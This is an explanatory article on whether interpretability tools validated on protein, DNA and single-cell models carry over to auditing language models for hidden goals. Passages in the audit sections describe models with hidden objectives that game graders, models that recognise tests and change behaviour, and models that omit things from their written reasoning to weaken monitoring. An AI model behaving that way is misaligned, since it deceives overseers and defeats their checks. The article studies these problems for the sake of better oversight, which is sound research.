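# Whether interpretability validated on biological models transfers to auditing language models for misalignment

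## What are biological models, interpretability and alignment audits?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network represents and computes internally. Researchers developed many of its current tools on language models and have since applied them to biological models, which are large neural networks trained on biological data such as protein sequences, DNA or the gene activity of single cells. Safety researchers want to use the same tools in alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. Biologists can often check a finding against decades of laboratory work, but auditors mostly have no comparable evidence, so it matters whether a tool's success on biological models is a reason to trust it more in an audit of a language model.

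In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) searched ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, for recurring patterns of internal activity, called "features". One feature activates on part of the binding site of kinases, a large family of enzymes. This part is the helix and strand just before the loop where the enzyme catalyzes its reaction. Researchers can check this interpretation against Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, which shows the amino acids that biologists have marked as the binding site.

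Suppose an auditor finds a feature in a language model that is strongest on passages where people lie to each other, and a labelling program has named it "deception". The feature fires while the model answers a question about its own goals. The model may be lying, or the question may merely resemble stories about lying in the training text. The auditor has no database of language models' intentions to check, and asking the model is little help because its honesty is in doubt.

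Ground truth means an answer that somebody knows independently of the method under test. Swiss-Prot supplies ground truth about the world: where the binding site lies. The auditor needs ground truth about the model. (Strictly, the biologist may lack this too, since a database entry cannot establish that ESM-2 uses the feature when it makes a prediction.)

### What biological models take in and predict

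ESM-2 takes in a protein as a string of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Training hides some of the amino acids at random, and the model assigns a probability to each candidate for each gap. Training minimises the sum of −log p over the hidden positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the original amino acid (*Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*). A p of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a p of 0.05 adds about 3. The training data contained roughly 65 million distinct sequences, and the models in the family range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

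Evo 2 predicts the next nucleotide in a DNA sequence, one of four chemical letters, from the ones before it. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* likens this to how language models learn to predict the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained the largest version, with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from across the tree of life. The genes in that data were not marked, yet when the team changed single letters near the starts of genes, the likelihood that Evo 2 assigned to the sequence shifted strongly at the start codon, the three letters that open a gene. After that, the effect rose and fell every three letters, matching the three-letter units in which DNA encodes proteins.

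Geneformer takes a single cell as input, represented as a ranked list of genes. Genes in a cell have no natural order, as words in a sentence do, so Geneformer's developers divide each gene's activity by its typical activity across the whole training set and sort the genes from highest to lowest. The division lowers the rank of "housekeeping" genes, which are active in nearly every cell, and raises the rank of genes that are unusually active in this one. The model is trained to predict hidden genes from the visible ones, out of a vocabulary of 20,271. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, trained versions with up to 316 million parameters on about 104 million human cells.

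Biological models such as ESM-2 are trained much like language models in their first stage. Both learn to predict hidden pieces of data from the surrounding context, at enormous scale. Nobody labels binding sites for ESM-2 or nouns for a language model, so researchers have to find whatever categories the network forms during training.

After that first stage, developers train language models further on conversations and tasks, rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Auditors worry about unintended goals largely because of this later training. ESM-2 and Evo 2 got their abilities from prediction alone, and nobody can converse with them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Evo 2 with the Arc Institute, the nonprofit behind the model. Its *Interpreting Evo 2* notes that users can prompt a language model toward a behaviour but cannot do so with a model that "only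 speaks nucleotide". A model that nobody can question cannot conceal a goal under questioning, so the auditor's central problem hardly arises for it. Language is easier to work with in one respect, though, because anyone can read the sentence on which a feature fires, while even experts struggle to read raw DNA.

### Activations, probes and ablation

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. The smallest ESM-2 produces 320 of them for each amino acid at each of its six layers. Most of these numbers do not stand for a single concept. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction (a particular mixture of all the numbers) and letting the directions overlap. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features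 in Language Models* that this works only if each concept is rarely active, because otherwise the overlapping directions would interfere with one another too often.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. In a later project, Goodfire left Evo 2 unchanged and trained a lightweight classifier on its activations to predict whether a genetic variant is likely to cause disease. Like every probe, this classifier needed labeled examples to learn from, in this case variants whose effects were already known. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

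Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes or overwrites the component and watches what changes. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes. When they removed it, the model's score for "s" as the next piece of text dropped more than any other score, as expected if the model relies on the feature to write words like "let's".

They also tested the features by overwriting them. In one story, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice hands a snack to somebody, which the model should complete with "Bob". The team ran the model on the same story with Vanessa in Bob's place, recorded the features, wrote some of them into the run about Bob, and measured how far the prediction moved toward the one for Vanessa. The fewer features it takes to move the answer, the more precisely the researcher has located what the model uses. The team had to replace fewer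 of their features than directions found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

### Sparse autoencoders

Where did the apostrophe feature come from? Nobody trained a probe for apostrophes. It came from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. Each feature is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for one concept. In the compact notation of Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, an encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths h, and a decoder turns h back into an approximation of x:

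$$h = \sigma(E x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = D h + b_{dec}$$

E and D are tables of learned weights, and the two b terms are learned offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The function σ has the job of setting most strengths to zero. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and training then minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths and charges a price λ for them, so that the SAE learns to get by with few. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead imposed the limit directly. Their TopK rule keeps the k largest strengths and zeroes the rest, which guarantees

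$$\|h\|_0 \le k$$

where the left side counts the non-zero entries. The price term becomes unnecessary, and with it goes a side effect, a tendency to shrink every strength toward zero. For Evo 2, Goodfire used a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs at once, so that one stretch of DNA can draw on more features than another.

For example, suppose the activation has two numbers and the list has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and only one feature can be active at a time (k = 1). For x = (1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes strengths of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the last being 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6. TopK keeps only the 2.0, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which reconstructs x exactly. The first two features could also reconstruct x exactly, with strengths 1.2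 and 1.6, but that would use two features instead of one and raise the penalty term from 2.0λ to 2.8λ. Ablating the third feature subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0, 0) as the input to the rest of the model.

With x = (1.3, 1.5), the fit is no longer perfect. The third feature again has the highest value, 1.98, and the reconstruction is about (1.19, 1.58). No active feature accounts for the small remainder. In real models the remainder can be large. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and replaced the true activations with its reconstructions. GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An auditor who reads only the features could therefore miss a hidden goal represented in the remainder.

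An SAE produces numbered directions, or features, that still need labels. Cunningham and colleagues used an automatic procedure in which a language model reads passages where a feature fires and writes a description of the feature. The model then uses only the description to predict how strongly the feature fires on other passages, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. For the first five features in one layer, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The lowest-scoring description, "actions performed by a subject or object", did not help predict how strongly its feature fired.

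A good score can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores highly because it covers every case where the feature fires, but it also covers many where the feature doesn't fire. The label "deception" on the auditor's feature could be too broad in the same way.

### What an alignment audit looks for

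The hardest target for an audit is a hidden objective, which is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose when asked. For example, a model might learn in training to write whatever an automatic grader scores highly, true or not, while claiming to care only about accuracy. Its answers may look fine for a long time, because the answers that score highly are usually also the accurate ones.

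Auditors use black-box tools, such as interviewing the model, which need only its inputs and outputs, and white-box tools, such as probes, ablation and SAEs, which read or change its internals. A natural measure of an audit is its sensitivity, the share of faulty models it detects. Measuring this requires models with known faults, so researchers build model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to have such a fault.

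Black-box testing can fail when a model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour, and this weakness grows with the model's ability. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based partly on interviews with 25 experts, calls this evaluation gaming and reports that it already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

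Until now, auditors have had a partial remedy in visible reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models write before they answer. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists this text separately from a model's activations and actions. The distinction matters because the text may not record everything the network computed.

That remedy is becoming less reliable. In December 2026 the institute published results from pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models can now solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and they have become better at leaving things out of their written reasoning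 when instructed to. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as developers scale models up.

If a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, an auditor has good reason to examine its activations, where that reasoning must take place. The *Loss of Oversight* study describes white-box methods as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for oversight lost elsewhere. Simple probes have begun to enter production, while more advanced techniques remain experimental in audits. AISI also says that future models may not have the human-interpretable internal representations found in today's models.

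### What "transfer" could mean

Biological models look like an attractive place to test interpretability tools, because researchers can at least find out when a tool is wrong. But the claim that successes in biology "transfer" to safety can mean three things, and any one could be true without the others.

Transfer can mean that the method works in the new setting. So far, SAEs have moved mainly from language to biology. Cunningham and colleagues applied them to language models in 2023, Simon and Zou applied them to protein models a year later, and Goodfire used techniques it had developed on language models to study Evo 2. Adapting a method can take substantial work. Migliorini and colleagues studied Boltz-2, which predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them, and which keeps a separate set of numbers for every pair of positions in its input. A chain of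 500 amino acids has 250,000 such pairs, and applying a standard SAE to each would produce too many features to examine, so they first had to compress the pairs into a summary for each position. An improvement made for biology could likewise be applied to language models, and researchers would learn fairly soon whether it ran and produced sensible features.

A stronger claim is that evidence of reliability also carries over, so that if SAE features repeatedly match known biology, an auditor should be more confident that a "deception" feature is what its label suggests. This claim has some support. The algorithm is the same, the networks are similar and learn by similar prediction tasks, and a method that recovers real structure without being told what to look for has passed a test it could have failed. But a binding site is a property of the input and sits at definite positions in a sequence,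 while a hidden objective is a disposition of the model. The objective need not correspond to any particular word in the text, and training may even have rewarded the model for hiding it. Success at finding binding sites is therefore weak evidence that a method can find hidden objectives, unless someone can show that it fails at both tasks for the same reasons.

Transfer can also involve money, staff and access. Paid work on scientific models can support people who know how to analyze a network's internals, and they can later work on audits whether or not the evidence transfers. Access transfers less easily than skill, because Evo 2's developers released its parameters, code and training data publicly, while the companies behind the strongest language models keep theirs closed. An outside auditor cannot run an SAE on activations that the developer does not share.

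## How are interpretability findings checked in biology?

A researcher who thinks a feature in a protein model represents a binding site can compare it with a curated database, use it to predict data that wasn't used to find it, change it inside the model and observe the output, or run a laboratory experiment. These checks are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and each can refute a different claim.

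| Check | Claim that a failure would refute |
|---|---|
| Match with a curated database | The feature follows this known biological concept |
| Prediction on new data | The pattern holds beyond the examples that suggested it |
| Intervention in the model | The model's output depends on the feature |
| Laboratory experiment | The biological claim drawn from the feature is true |

The order is only rough, because interventions give evidence about the model and laboratory experiments about the world. A drug developer whose experiment works may not care whether the model ever used the feature, but that is the main thing an auditor of a language model needs to know.

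### Matching features to known biology

The scoring method in InterPLM is now commonly used. Simon and Zou trained SAEs on every layer of the smallest ESM-2 model, using 5 million protein sequences, and each SAE learned 10,240 features. They then converted the Swiss-Prot annotations for 50,000 proteins into yes-or-no labels for every amino acid, such as whether it lies in a certain kind of domain (a section of a protein that folds as a unit). Of the resulting concepts, 433 were common enough to score.

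A feature varies in strength, so the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1 and tried five cut-offs between 0 and 0.8, counting the feature as "on" above the cut-off. For each pair of feature and concept, they kept the cut-off that gave the best score.

The score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "on" amino acids that lie inside the concept. For recall, Simon and Zou count a domain as found if the feature is on anywhere inside it. The usual measure, the share of the concept's amino acids where the feature is on, penalises a feature for being specific. For example, one feature fires on just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, where the domain is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect on the 45 examples in the test set, but its recall is 0.011 when counted by amino acid and 1.0 when counted by domain.

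$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one correct hit}}{\text{all domains of that kind}}$$

$$F1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the test proteins contain 20 zinc fingers, small domains that hold a zinc atom, each 30 amino acids long. A feature is active on 50 amino acids, 40 of them inside zinc fingers, and those 40 fall in 12 of the 20 domains. Precision, counted by amino acid, is 40/50 = 0.8. Recall, counted by domain, is 12/20 = 0.6. F1 is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.69. Ordinary recall, counted by amino acid, would be 40/600, which would give an F1 of only about 0.12.

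Simon and Zou counted a feature as matching a concept if the F1 score exceeded 0.5. This is a fairly low bar, because a feature that hits every domain passes with a precision just above one third, which means it can be on outside the concept almost twice as often as inside it. To guard against lucky matches, they chose the feature-concept pairs on one half of the proteins and required them to pass again on the other half. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer passed, compared with at most 46 of the model's original activations taken one at a time. The features covered 143 distinct concepts, while the single activations covered 15.

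An SAE might also find such features because proteins contain strong patterns, regardless of what the model has learned. Simon and Zou tested this by shuffling ESM-2's weights and training new SAEs on the scrambled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds still tracked individual types of amino acid. A feature that fires on binding sites is therefore evidence that the model learned something in training, while one that fires on glycine is not.

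*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) applied the same scoring to 476 concepts and compared two sizes of ESM-2. In the 3-billion-parameter model, features matched 233 concepts at F1 above 0.5. In the 8-million-parameter model, they matched 95 with a TopK SAE and 72 with a nested Matryoshka SAE. Most of the gain came from domains. The larger model's features matched about 76% of the domain concepts but only five or six of the 37 motifs, which are short sequence patterns with a shared function.

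Simon and Zou had found 143 concepts in the 8-million-parameter model. The two studies used different concept lists and SAE settings, and Simon and Zou had trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept those that best matched Swiss-Prot. These differences probably explain part of the gap. The count depends on the SAE as well as the model. If no feature matches a concept, the model may still represent it in a form that the SAE did not isolate.

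Databases have gaps too. Swiss-Prot concepts account for less than 20% of InterPLM's features. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short motifs in organisms such as plants and animals held only about 350 of them in 2025. When a feature fires where the database has no label, either the feature or the database could be wrong. One of Simon and Zou's features fires on a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein, so the apparent error was a missing annotation in Swiss-Prot. Checking a second source matters because researchers could otherwise excuse a bad feature by blaming the database.

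Comparing SAE features with biological annotations provides much weaker evidence if the SAE was trained using those annotations. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProtSAE* that ordinary SAE features often mix several concepts, and they use annotations to guide their SAE's training. The resulting features match biology better, but because they were trained to do so, a good match shows no more than a successful probe would.

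On Evo 2, Goodfire used the same domain-level F1 to match SAE features with known elements of the genome. Some features mark the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that carry instructions for a protein, and introns, the parts between them that the cell cuts out. Others correspond to shapes in the folded protein, such as helices and sheets, although Evo 2 takes only DNA as input. Around one gene in the bacterium *E. coli*, Goodfire laid these features over the folded protein, and they lined up with the matching shapes. The folded structure was predicted by AlphaFold 3 rather than measured, so Goodfire was comparing one model's internals with another model's prediction. AlphaFold is accurate enough for that comparison to be informative.

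### Predicting new data

When researchers search thousands of features for one that matches a database, they can find a match by chance, but a chance match is less likely to hold on new data. The Evo 2 team took exon and intron features found in the human genome and tested them on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. The features also identified the mammoth's exons and introns. This is a fairly easy test, since mammoth genes closely resemble those of other mammals.

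The Evo 2 team reported a feature that fires on prophages, which are viral genomes lodged in a bacterium's DNA. In a tougher test by an outside group, *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) ran this feature across 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it produced a noisy background or fired in the wrong places. After the researchers smoothed and grouped the signal, it reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

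So the label "prophage" describes only what the feature tends to fire on. The Evo 2 team had themselves found that it also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store after an infection, and that it keeps firing when the letters of the spacers are scrambled. They concluded that Evo 2 had linked spacers with viruses and had not simply memorised viral sequences. That may be right, but the feature can still fire where there is no viral sequence.

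Another claim about Evo 2 is that it represents the tree of life as a manifold, a curved surface within the space of activations. Goodfire lists this among its findings in *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent attempt to reproduce the result, describes the method. Evo 2 reads samples covering about 5% of each bacterial genome, and the researcher averages the activations into a single point per species. Goodfire did this for more than 2,400 species.

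A straight line between two distant points on a curved surface cuts through the curve, so Goodfire connected each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route along those connections. These distances had a correlation of 0.78 with distances on a reference tree of bacterial evolution. Goodfire also trained a linear projection to reproduce the tree's distances directly, and this reached a correlation of 0.98 on groups of species left out of the training. The projection is in effect a probe, so the 0.98 shows that the information is present and easy to extract. The 0.78 is better evidence of how the model arranges species by itself.

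The replication used 2,458 species and got 0.379 for the routes and 0.504 for the projection. It scored the projection on the same species used to train it, which would normally inflate the score. Close relatives tended to cluster, which supports the general finding, but the strength of the effect is unsettled. The replicators had four and a half days and one graphics processor. They suspect the discrepancy comes from their choice of species, which they drew from only three chunks of Evo 2's training data, but they could not check this because Goodfire had not specified which species it used.

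EVEE, the Evo Variant Effect Explorer, is by far the largest test of this kind. Goodfire built it with the Mayo Clinic around its Evo 2 probe for disease-causing variants. The labels come from ClinVar, a public database of human variants (Goodfire, *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*). The usual measure for such a probe is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disease-causing variant scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, a variant type absent from its training data.

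Evo 2's activations clearly contain a lot of information about which variants cause disease, but the evidence about why a given variant does so is much weaker. Goodfire trained more probes to recognise known elements, such as the sites where the cell cuts out introns, and measured how much each variant changed the probes' predictions. A language model then turned these changes into a written explanation. Goodfire had a language model score the explanations of 154 well-documented variants for accuracy and detail. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 when the model writing them saw only basic facts about the variant. No biologist or experiment confirmed the proposed mechanisms. Researchers can't use ClinVar to check the most useful cases either, because the effects of about 2 million of its 4.2 million variants are unknown.

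### Changing the model

None of these comparisons shows that a model relies on a feature. The review *From conservation scores to language models* makes this point about attention, the part of a network that determines how strongly each position in a sequence draws on the others. In one protein model, up to 63% of the strongest attention links joined amino acids that touch in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance, but this correlation does not show that the model relies on those links.

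Simon and Zou tested whether ESM-2 uses its features by changing them directly. Collagen, the main protein in skin and tendon, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three of their features activate on this pattern. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places further on. When they increased the three features at the visible glycine only, the model assigned a higher probability to glycine at the hidden position. For comparison, they increased features that activate on any glycine, which changed the prediction only at the edited position. The change at the hidden position shows that the rest of the network uses the pattern features.

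The researchers picked this pattern partly because it is simple. Success is hard to measure for most biological concepts. For example, nobody can say exactly which amino acids the model should predict when a "binding site" feature increases.

Parsan and colleagues had a better test in ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's folded shape from the activations of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. They first replaced the final layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and removed those of the other layers. On 17 proteins with known structures, ESMFold's average error was 3.2 ångströms (an ångström is about the size of an atom), compared with 3.1 normally. With all of ESM-2's activations removed, the error rose to 15.1. The SAE had kept nearly everything ESMFold needs, a better result than Gao and colleagues got with GPT-4.

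While ESMFold predicted the shape of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, Parsan and colleagues turned down an SAE feature that tracks how strongly amino acids repel water. The predicted surface exposed to water grew by 31.5%. The predicted shape changed noticeably even when ESMFold received the correct amino acid sequence and only the activations differed. This is good evidence that ESMFold's output depends on that direction in the activations, but it isn't evidence about myoglobin itself, whose real shape doesn't change when the model is altered. Parsan and colleagues add that a simple probe might have worked just as well as the SAE feature.

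### From a model's internals to a blood test

The most complete example so far starts with a feature and ends with a prediction about patients. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA that included these fragments, and on methyl groups, the chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people at Oxford University, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

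Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company investigated which signals the classifier was using. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected that to be the main signal. Probes showed that Pleiades's last layer encodes both the methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which of these mattered for the diagnosis, Goodfire trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradient attribution, which estimates how much a slight change in each feature would shift the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

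That gave Goodfire a hypothesis it could test without Pleiades, which was that fragment lengths in blood should by themselves help to tell people with Alzheimer's from people without it. Goodfire computed seven length statistics, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478 candidate measurements. With so many candidates and only 81 people, some would look useful by luck, so Goodfire repeated the selection on 100 random resamplings of the data and kept the 11 measurements that were selected at least 90 times. It then used these in a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose weights can be read directly.

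The stronger test used 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the Oxford group mainly in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. The simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). Classifiers that Goodfire built the same way from methylation or from the types of cell the fragments came from reached 0.55 and 0.54, close to guessing. Combining all three kinds of measurement gave 0.84.

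The result could have refuted the hypothesis, because a useless signal would have scored around 0.5 on the new group. The interval for fragment length just excludes 0.5, but the group had only 25 people. If 12 of them had the disease, the AUROC would be based on 12 × 13 = 156 comparisons between a patient and a healthy person, and a single unusual patient would affect 13 of them. The claim that fragment length works better than methylation is also tentative, because the interval for methylation runs from 0.29 to 0.79 and overlaps heavily with the one for fragment length.

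Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. The company takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to brain diseases. But if clinics had handled the Alzheimer's samples differently from the healthy ones in a way that affects how DNA breaks, a classifier could learn that difference, and it would also fail on Parkinson's samples. Goodfire acknowledges that it cannot tell from its analysis whether fragment length tracks the disease or correlates with a confounder. The change of cohort makes it less likely that the signal is an accident of the Oxford samples, but it doesn't rule out a confounder present in both cohorts.

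Goodfire wrote at the time that validation in larger cohorts was under way. No result appears to have come out since, and the company's summary of its life-science work still cites only the independent cohort. On present evidence, the finding is better described as a promising hypothesis, although the same page calls the study the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Still, interpretability gave Goodfire a reason to look at fragment length first, and fragment length passed a test on new people that two more conventional signals failed.

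### Laboratory experiments

Existing laboratory measurements of a variant's effect offer a stronger check than labels in the ClinVar database, which record somebody's judgement of that effect. In a deep mutational scan, researchers make thousands of altered versions of a gene and measure how well each one works. *Interpretable variant effect prediction*, the EVEE paper by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, reports that the probe's predictions carry over to scans of the genes BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR. This again tests the probe, not the written explanations.

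*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* comes closer to testing what features mean. The study matched SAE features to annotations such as "ATP binding site", then examined how those features change when a variant changes one amino acid. The more positions at which a variant silenced a concept feature, the more function the protein had lost in the scans. The SAE was not trained on the scan data. There would have been no reason to expect this relationship if the features were unrelated to how proteins work.

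In both cases the experiments were already finished, so the researchers could have chosen the analysis that fitted best, even unintentionally. Researchers can prevent this by writing down what the feature implies, and which result would count against it, before they run the experiment. None of the studies discussed here does this for a claim derived from a model's internals.

Some studies come close to testing an interpretability finding in the laboratory. In the version of the Evo 2 paper that *Nature* published in 2026, Brixi and colleagues generated DNA with chosen patterns of chromatin, the packaging of DNA inside a cell, and confirmed the patterns experimentally. But other predictive models guided the design, not sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, so the result supports Evo 2 as a design tool without showing whether anyone has interpreted it correctly. *Mechanistic interpretability of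 fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* used an SAE to identify amino acids that may help nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Some were already known to do so, and the study calls the new ones candidates.

Goodfire calls experimental validation "the necessary next step" for EVEE, and a prediction from Simon and Zou's work could be tested this way. One of their features activates right beside the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound. Swiss-Prot records those sites for one of the enzymes, and Simon and Zou used the feature to suggest where they lie in related enzymes that have no such record. A laboratory could mutate the suggested amino acids and some of their neighbours, one at a time, and measure how well each altered enzyme binds the sugar compound. If mutating the suggested amino acids weakened binding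 no more than mutating the neighbours, the prediction would be wrong, even if the feature had a high F1 score.

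## What does a match with known biology fail to show?

If a laboratory ran that experiment and found that the suggested amino acids did bind the sugar compound, biologists would learn something about the enzymes, but not whether ESM-2 uses the feature. A match with Swiss-Prot doesn't show whether the model uses the feature either.

Conversely, a finding can be true of the model but not of the world. Goodfire's Alzheimer's classifier apparently relied on the length of DNA fragments. This would still be true of the classifier even if fragment length turned out to reflect only how clinics had stored the blood.

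For an audit, whether the model's answers depend on a "deception" feature matters far more than how well that feature describes human lying. A model could even pursue a goal based on a quirk of the program that graded its answers in training, and no catalogue of real things would include that quirk.

### Reading gene regulation from attention

Single-cell models provide the clearest case of a good match with known biology that shows little. Some genes encode transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. Researchers hoped to infer which genes regulate which from the attention in Geneformer and in scGPT, a similar model trained on about 33 million human cells. They reasoned that if the model draws heavily on gene A when it processes gene B, then A may regulate B. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this idea in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability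 Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, using 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests across four cell types.

Geneformer's attention matched known biology. In the late layers, it agreed with TRRUST, a curated database of transcription factors and the genes they control, with an AUROC of up to 0.75. In the earliest layer, it agreed better with a database of protein interactions. Researchers who stopped there could have reported that Geneformer had learned how genes regulate one another.

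Kendiukhov then compared attention with the results of an experiment in which biologists silenced 2,024 genes, one at a time, in the leukaemia cell line K562 and measured how the activity of the other genes changed. For each silenced gene that he could evaluate, he ranked the other genes by attention and calculated how well the ranking picked out those that had changed. He did the same with correlation, which measures how closely two genes' activity rises and falls together in untreated cells. He also tried three statistics that describe one gene at a time: its average activity, its variance, and its dropout rate, which is the share of cells in which the gene is not detected. He later repeated the comparison in retinal cells.

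| Predictor of which genes change | Leukaemia cells (AUROC) | Retinal cells (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three single-gene statistics | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Gain from adding attention to these | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In the leukaemia cells, the single-gene statistics scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on their own, compared with 0.70 for attention. Variance does well because some genes fluctuate a lot whatever happens to the cell, and those genes are the most likely to change when biologists silence any gene. A ranking by variance beat attention even though it is the same for every silenced gene and so contains no information about which gene regulates which.

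To test whether attention held information that the simple statistics lacked, Kendiukhov fitted a classifier to 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and another gene, with and without the attention scores. Adding the scores made no difference, and with that many pairs the test would almost certainly have detected a gain of 0.005.

In the retinal cells, attention clearly outperformed correlation because it was a better proxy for the single-gene statistics. Its gain over those statistics was again practically zero. A researcher who compared attention only with correlation could easily have mistaken the result for evidence that Geneformer had learned more than which genes tend to be active together.

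Kendiukhov acknowledges a weakness in this test. The effects of silencing a gene spread through the cell, so many of the genes that change are not its direct targets, and attention could in principle mark the direct ones. In the retinal cells, however, attention identified the direct targets listed in TRRUST hardly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.56.

### Removing the heads that matched best

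Comparing attention with the results of silencing genes still tests only how well it matches biology, so Kendiukhov removed parts of the model to learn about the model itself. Geneformer has 18 layers with 18 attention heads each, and each head computes its own pattern of attention. He ranked all 324 heads by how well they matched TRRUST, removed the best matches, and measured how well the remaining model's attention predicted the silencing results.

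Removing the 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads that look most like gene regulation left the AUROC between 0.701 and 0.704, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a highly significant change. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the heads that look most like gene regulation matter less to performance than randomly chosen heads.

The comparison with random heads is fragile, though. The drop was only 0.007, and removing 50 random heads did no significant harm either. The result for 20 heads probably depends on which ones were drawn.

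The way the score was measured may also have guaranteed part of the null result for the top heads. Removing every head in layer 14 left the score unchanged to four decimal places, as did switching off the feed-forward part, the other main component of a layer, in layers 13 to 15. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov also took the score after each removal from layer 13, removing anything in a later layer could not have changed it, because information only flows forward through the network. This affects the finding about the top heads because attention matches TRRUST best in late layers.

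Kendiukhov's check that his interventions had disrupted the model at all supports this reading. Disrupting the heads that best matched TRRUST changed Geneformer's output 23 times as much as disrupting the same number of random heads. Geneformer evidently uses the matching heads for something, but they don't help this particular method predict what happens when biologists silence a gene.

An auditor could make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose removing a suspicious component has no effect on a test of honesty. The component might be idle, or the test might measure something the component can't influence.

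### From attention to features

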